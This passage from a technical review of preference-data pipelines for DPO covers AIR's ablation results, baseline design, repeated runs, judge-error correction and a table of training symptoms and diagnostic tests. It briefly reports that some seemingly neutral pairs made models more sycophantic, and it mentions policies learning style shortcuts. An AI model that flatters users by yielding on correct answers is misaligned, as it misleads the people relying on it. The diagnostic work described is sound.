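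The test of high scores kept the distribution of gaps the same, so a wider gap can't explain the 9.35-point lead. But both responses in a high-scoring pair are better, so the test doesn't show how much the chosen response contributed on its own.

Mixing sources worked only when each source supplied both chosen and rejected responses. The next table shows the results when a response's source predicted whether it was labeled chosen or rejected.

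| Training pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Mixed, either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Policy's responses always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Outside responses always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When every chosen response came from outside the policy and every rejected one came from the policy itself, training lost nearly all its benefit and lowered the LiveBench score by five points. *AIR* attributes this to DPO lowering the probability of the policy's own responses. The policy could also learn to recognize where a response came from and ignore its quality, which would help explain why the reverse arrangement did badly too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar failure when they always preferred GPT-4 Turbo's new answers to the policy's.

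### Where AIR's 5.3 points came from

In the final experiment, the researchers added the best choices one after another, using 14,000 pairs each time. The last two columns below give separate averages for the three benchmarks that use a GPT judge and the two that don't. These averages exclude AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Average | Gain | GPT-judged tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | – | 30.0 | 40.0 |
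| Ordinary pairs, scored two at a time | 40.37 | – | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Score responses one at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Moderate score gaps | 42.60 | 0.45 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| High-scoring chosen responses | 43.96 | 1.36 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Mixed sources | 44.61 | 0.65 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Prompts with low variance | 45.68 | 1.07 | 47.9 | 42.4 |

The five steps added 5.31 points in total. Ordinary preference training had already added 6.34, so having preference data at all mattered more than the five steps combined. The steps raised scores by 7.6 points on the tests judged by GPT and by 1.9 on the others. Llama labelled the data, so this difference is unlikely to come from using the same model as labeller and judge, but Llama and GPT models may rate responses similarly.

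The gain from each step also depends on the order in which the steps are added. High-scoring chosen responses had a very large effect in a separate experiment but added only 1.36 points here, after other improvements. *AIR* reports no repeated runs, so the smallest gains, 0.45 and 0.65 points, could be noise. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and the final dataset is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of pairs in Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. The study is most useful as an example of how to run such a comparison, and a team can use its numbers as a starting point for its own tests.

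### A procedure for judging a pipeline

Before training, the team should choose a main measure and decide how large a gain would justify the extra cost. It then needs several baselines, each of which rules out a different explanation:

- The starting model shows what preference training adds in total.
- A random selection of ordinary pairs from the same prompts shows what the new choice adds.
- SFT on the chosen responses shows how much comes from imitation.
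- The same pairs with random labels show how much doesn't depend on the judge at all.

The datasets should have the same number of pairs and the same number of distinct prompts. If a filter keeps 14,000 of 30,000 pairs, the fair baseline is a random 14,000 from the same 30,000. The team should also record the number of generated tokens and judge calls, then run a second comparison in which the baseline gets the remaining budget. Each dataset needs the same search over learning rate and $\beta$, because settings tuned on the old data may not suit the new.

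Every important comparison needs repeated training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, three runs per dataset leave a standard error of about 1.6 points on the difference between two datasets' average scores, so a two-point gain would be weak evidence of a real improvement. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours of H100 processor time, so repetition is practical on small models. Checking that the runs really differ is also worthwhile. Li discovered that a software bug had fed every run the data in the same order, which made the results look perfectly stable.

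For open-ended answers, the team should use a judge from a different model family than the model that labelled the data, and show it each pair in both orders. The team should also repeat the judging, ideally five or more times, as Ayyagari recommends. If the answers are saved, this requires no further training or sampling of new answers.

People should then compare a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their labels can also correct the judge's scores. Suppose a judge marks 70% of a policy's answers as good. In the human-labelled sample, it marks 95% of the good answers as good, but also 40% of the bad ones. If $g$ is the true share of good answers, then $0.95g + 0.40(1-g) = 0.70$, so $g$ is about 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for these errors, with confidence intervals. The team should estimate the error rates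 separately for each policy, because a judge may be more lenient toward a familiar style.

Finally, the team can remove one choice at a time from the finished pipeline and retrain each time to see whether that choice still helps alongside the others. Adding the choices in a single order can't show this for every choice.

### Lost abilities and unintended traits

A regression test checks whether training has damaged something the model could already do. SynPO, for example, lowered Mistral's grade-school maths score. *What Works in Synthetic Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) is therefore too optimistic when it cites SynPO as evidence that careful alignment needn't reduce general abilities.

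Averages can hide such losses. In *Olmo 3*, preference training made the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model refuse fewer disguised harmful requests (72.5%, down from 80.9%) and answer more of the harmless requests that resemble them (96.4%, up from 88.1%). The average of the two figures would barely change, though a team might care about one much more than the other.

Some tests should stay unused until the end, because choosing a pipeline by its benchmark scores gradually fits it to those benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024) held back a separate set of tests and found that its development had partly overfitted to one maths benchmark. Olmo 3 also held back four safety tests. On one of them, StrongReject, the Instruct model's score fell from 93.5 to 89.2 after preference training.

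Unintended traits are harder to anticipate. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a model read training examples and predict what surprising behaviour they would produce. The paper grades these predictions against known side effects, so an answer of "none" counts as a miss. A team could use such a model to get ideas for tests, but not to prove that a dataset is safe. The pairs that made models more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' experiments looked neutral, so the trained policy also needs testing, for example by objecting to its correct answers.

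### Symptoms and the tests that separate their causes

Many of these checks reuse saved answers or existing pairs, so a team can try them before paying for another training run.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises but program-checked scores don't | Judge overlap, or better writing without better reasoning | Have an unrelated judge and people compare the same answers blind |
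| Win rate and length rise together | Length bias, or useful extra detail | Compare answers of similar length, then retrain on length-matched pairs |
| Two judges disagree about the winner | Shared style with one judge, or one weak judge | Have people label the prompts on which the judges disagree |
| A repeated experiment gives a different result | Judge noise, or training noise | Judge the saved answers again, then retrain with a new random seed |
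| The policy ranks training pairs almost perfectly but benchmarks barely move | A style shortcut, or rejected responses that are too poor | Train a style-only classifier, then replace the worst rejected responses |
| Training makes the policy worse than the starting model | Wrong labels, a source that predicts the label, or too high a learning rate | Check labels by hand, let each source win some pairs, and lower the learning rate in separate runs |
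| One skill declines | Too few relevant prompts, or too much training | Add prompts for that skill, and separately test earlier checkpoints |
| Public benchmarks improve but new questions don't | Leaked test questions, or overfitting to development tests | Search the data for test questions, then rescore without any matches |
| A habit appears that is rare in the data | A difference between the generators, or a biased judge | Test the generators for the habit, then relabel the same responses with another judge |
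| Adding pairs stops helping | Near-duplicates, noisy labels, or no skill left to learn from that source | Remove duplicates, relabel a sample, and try the same number of pairs from a new source |
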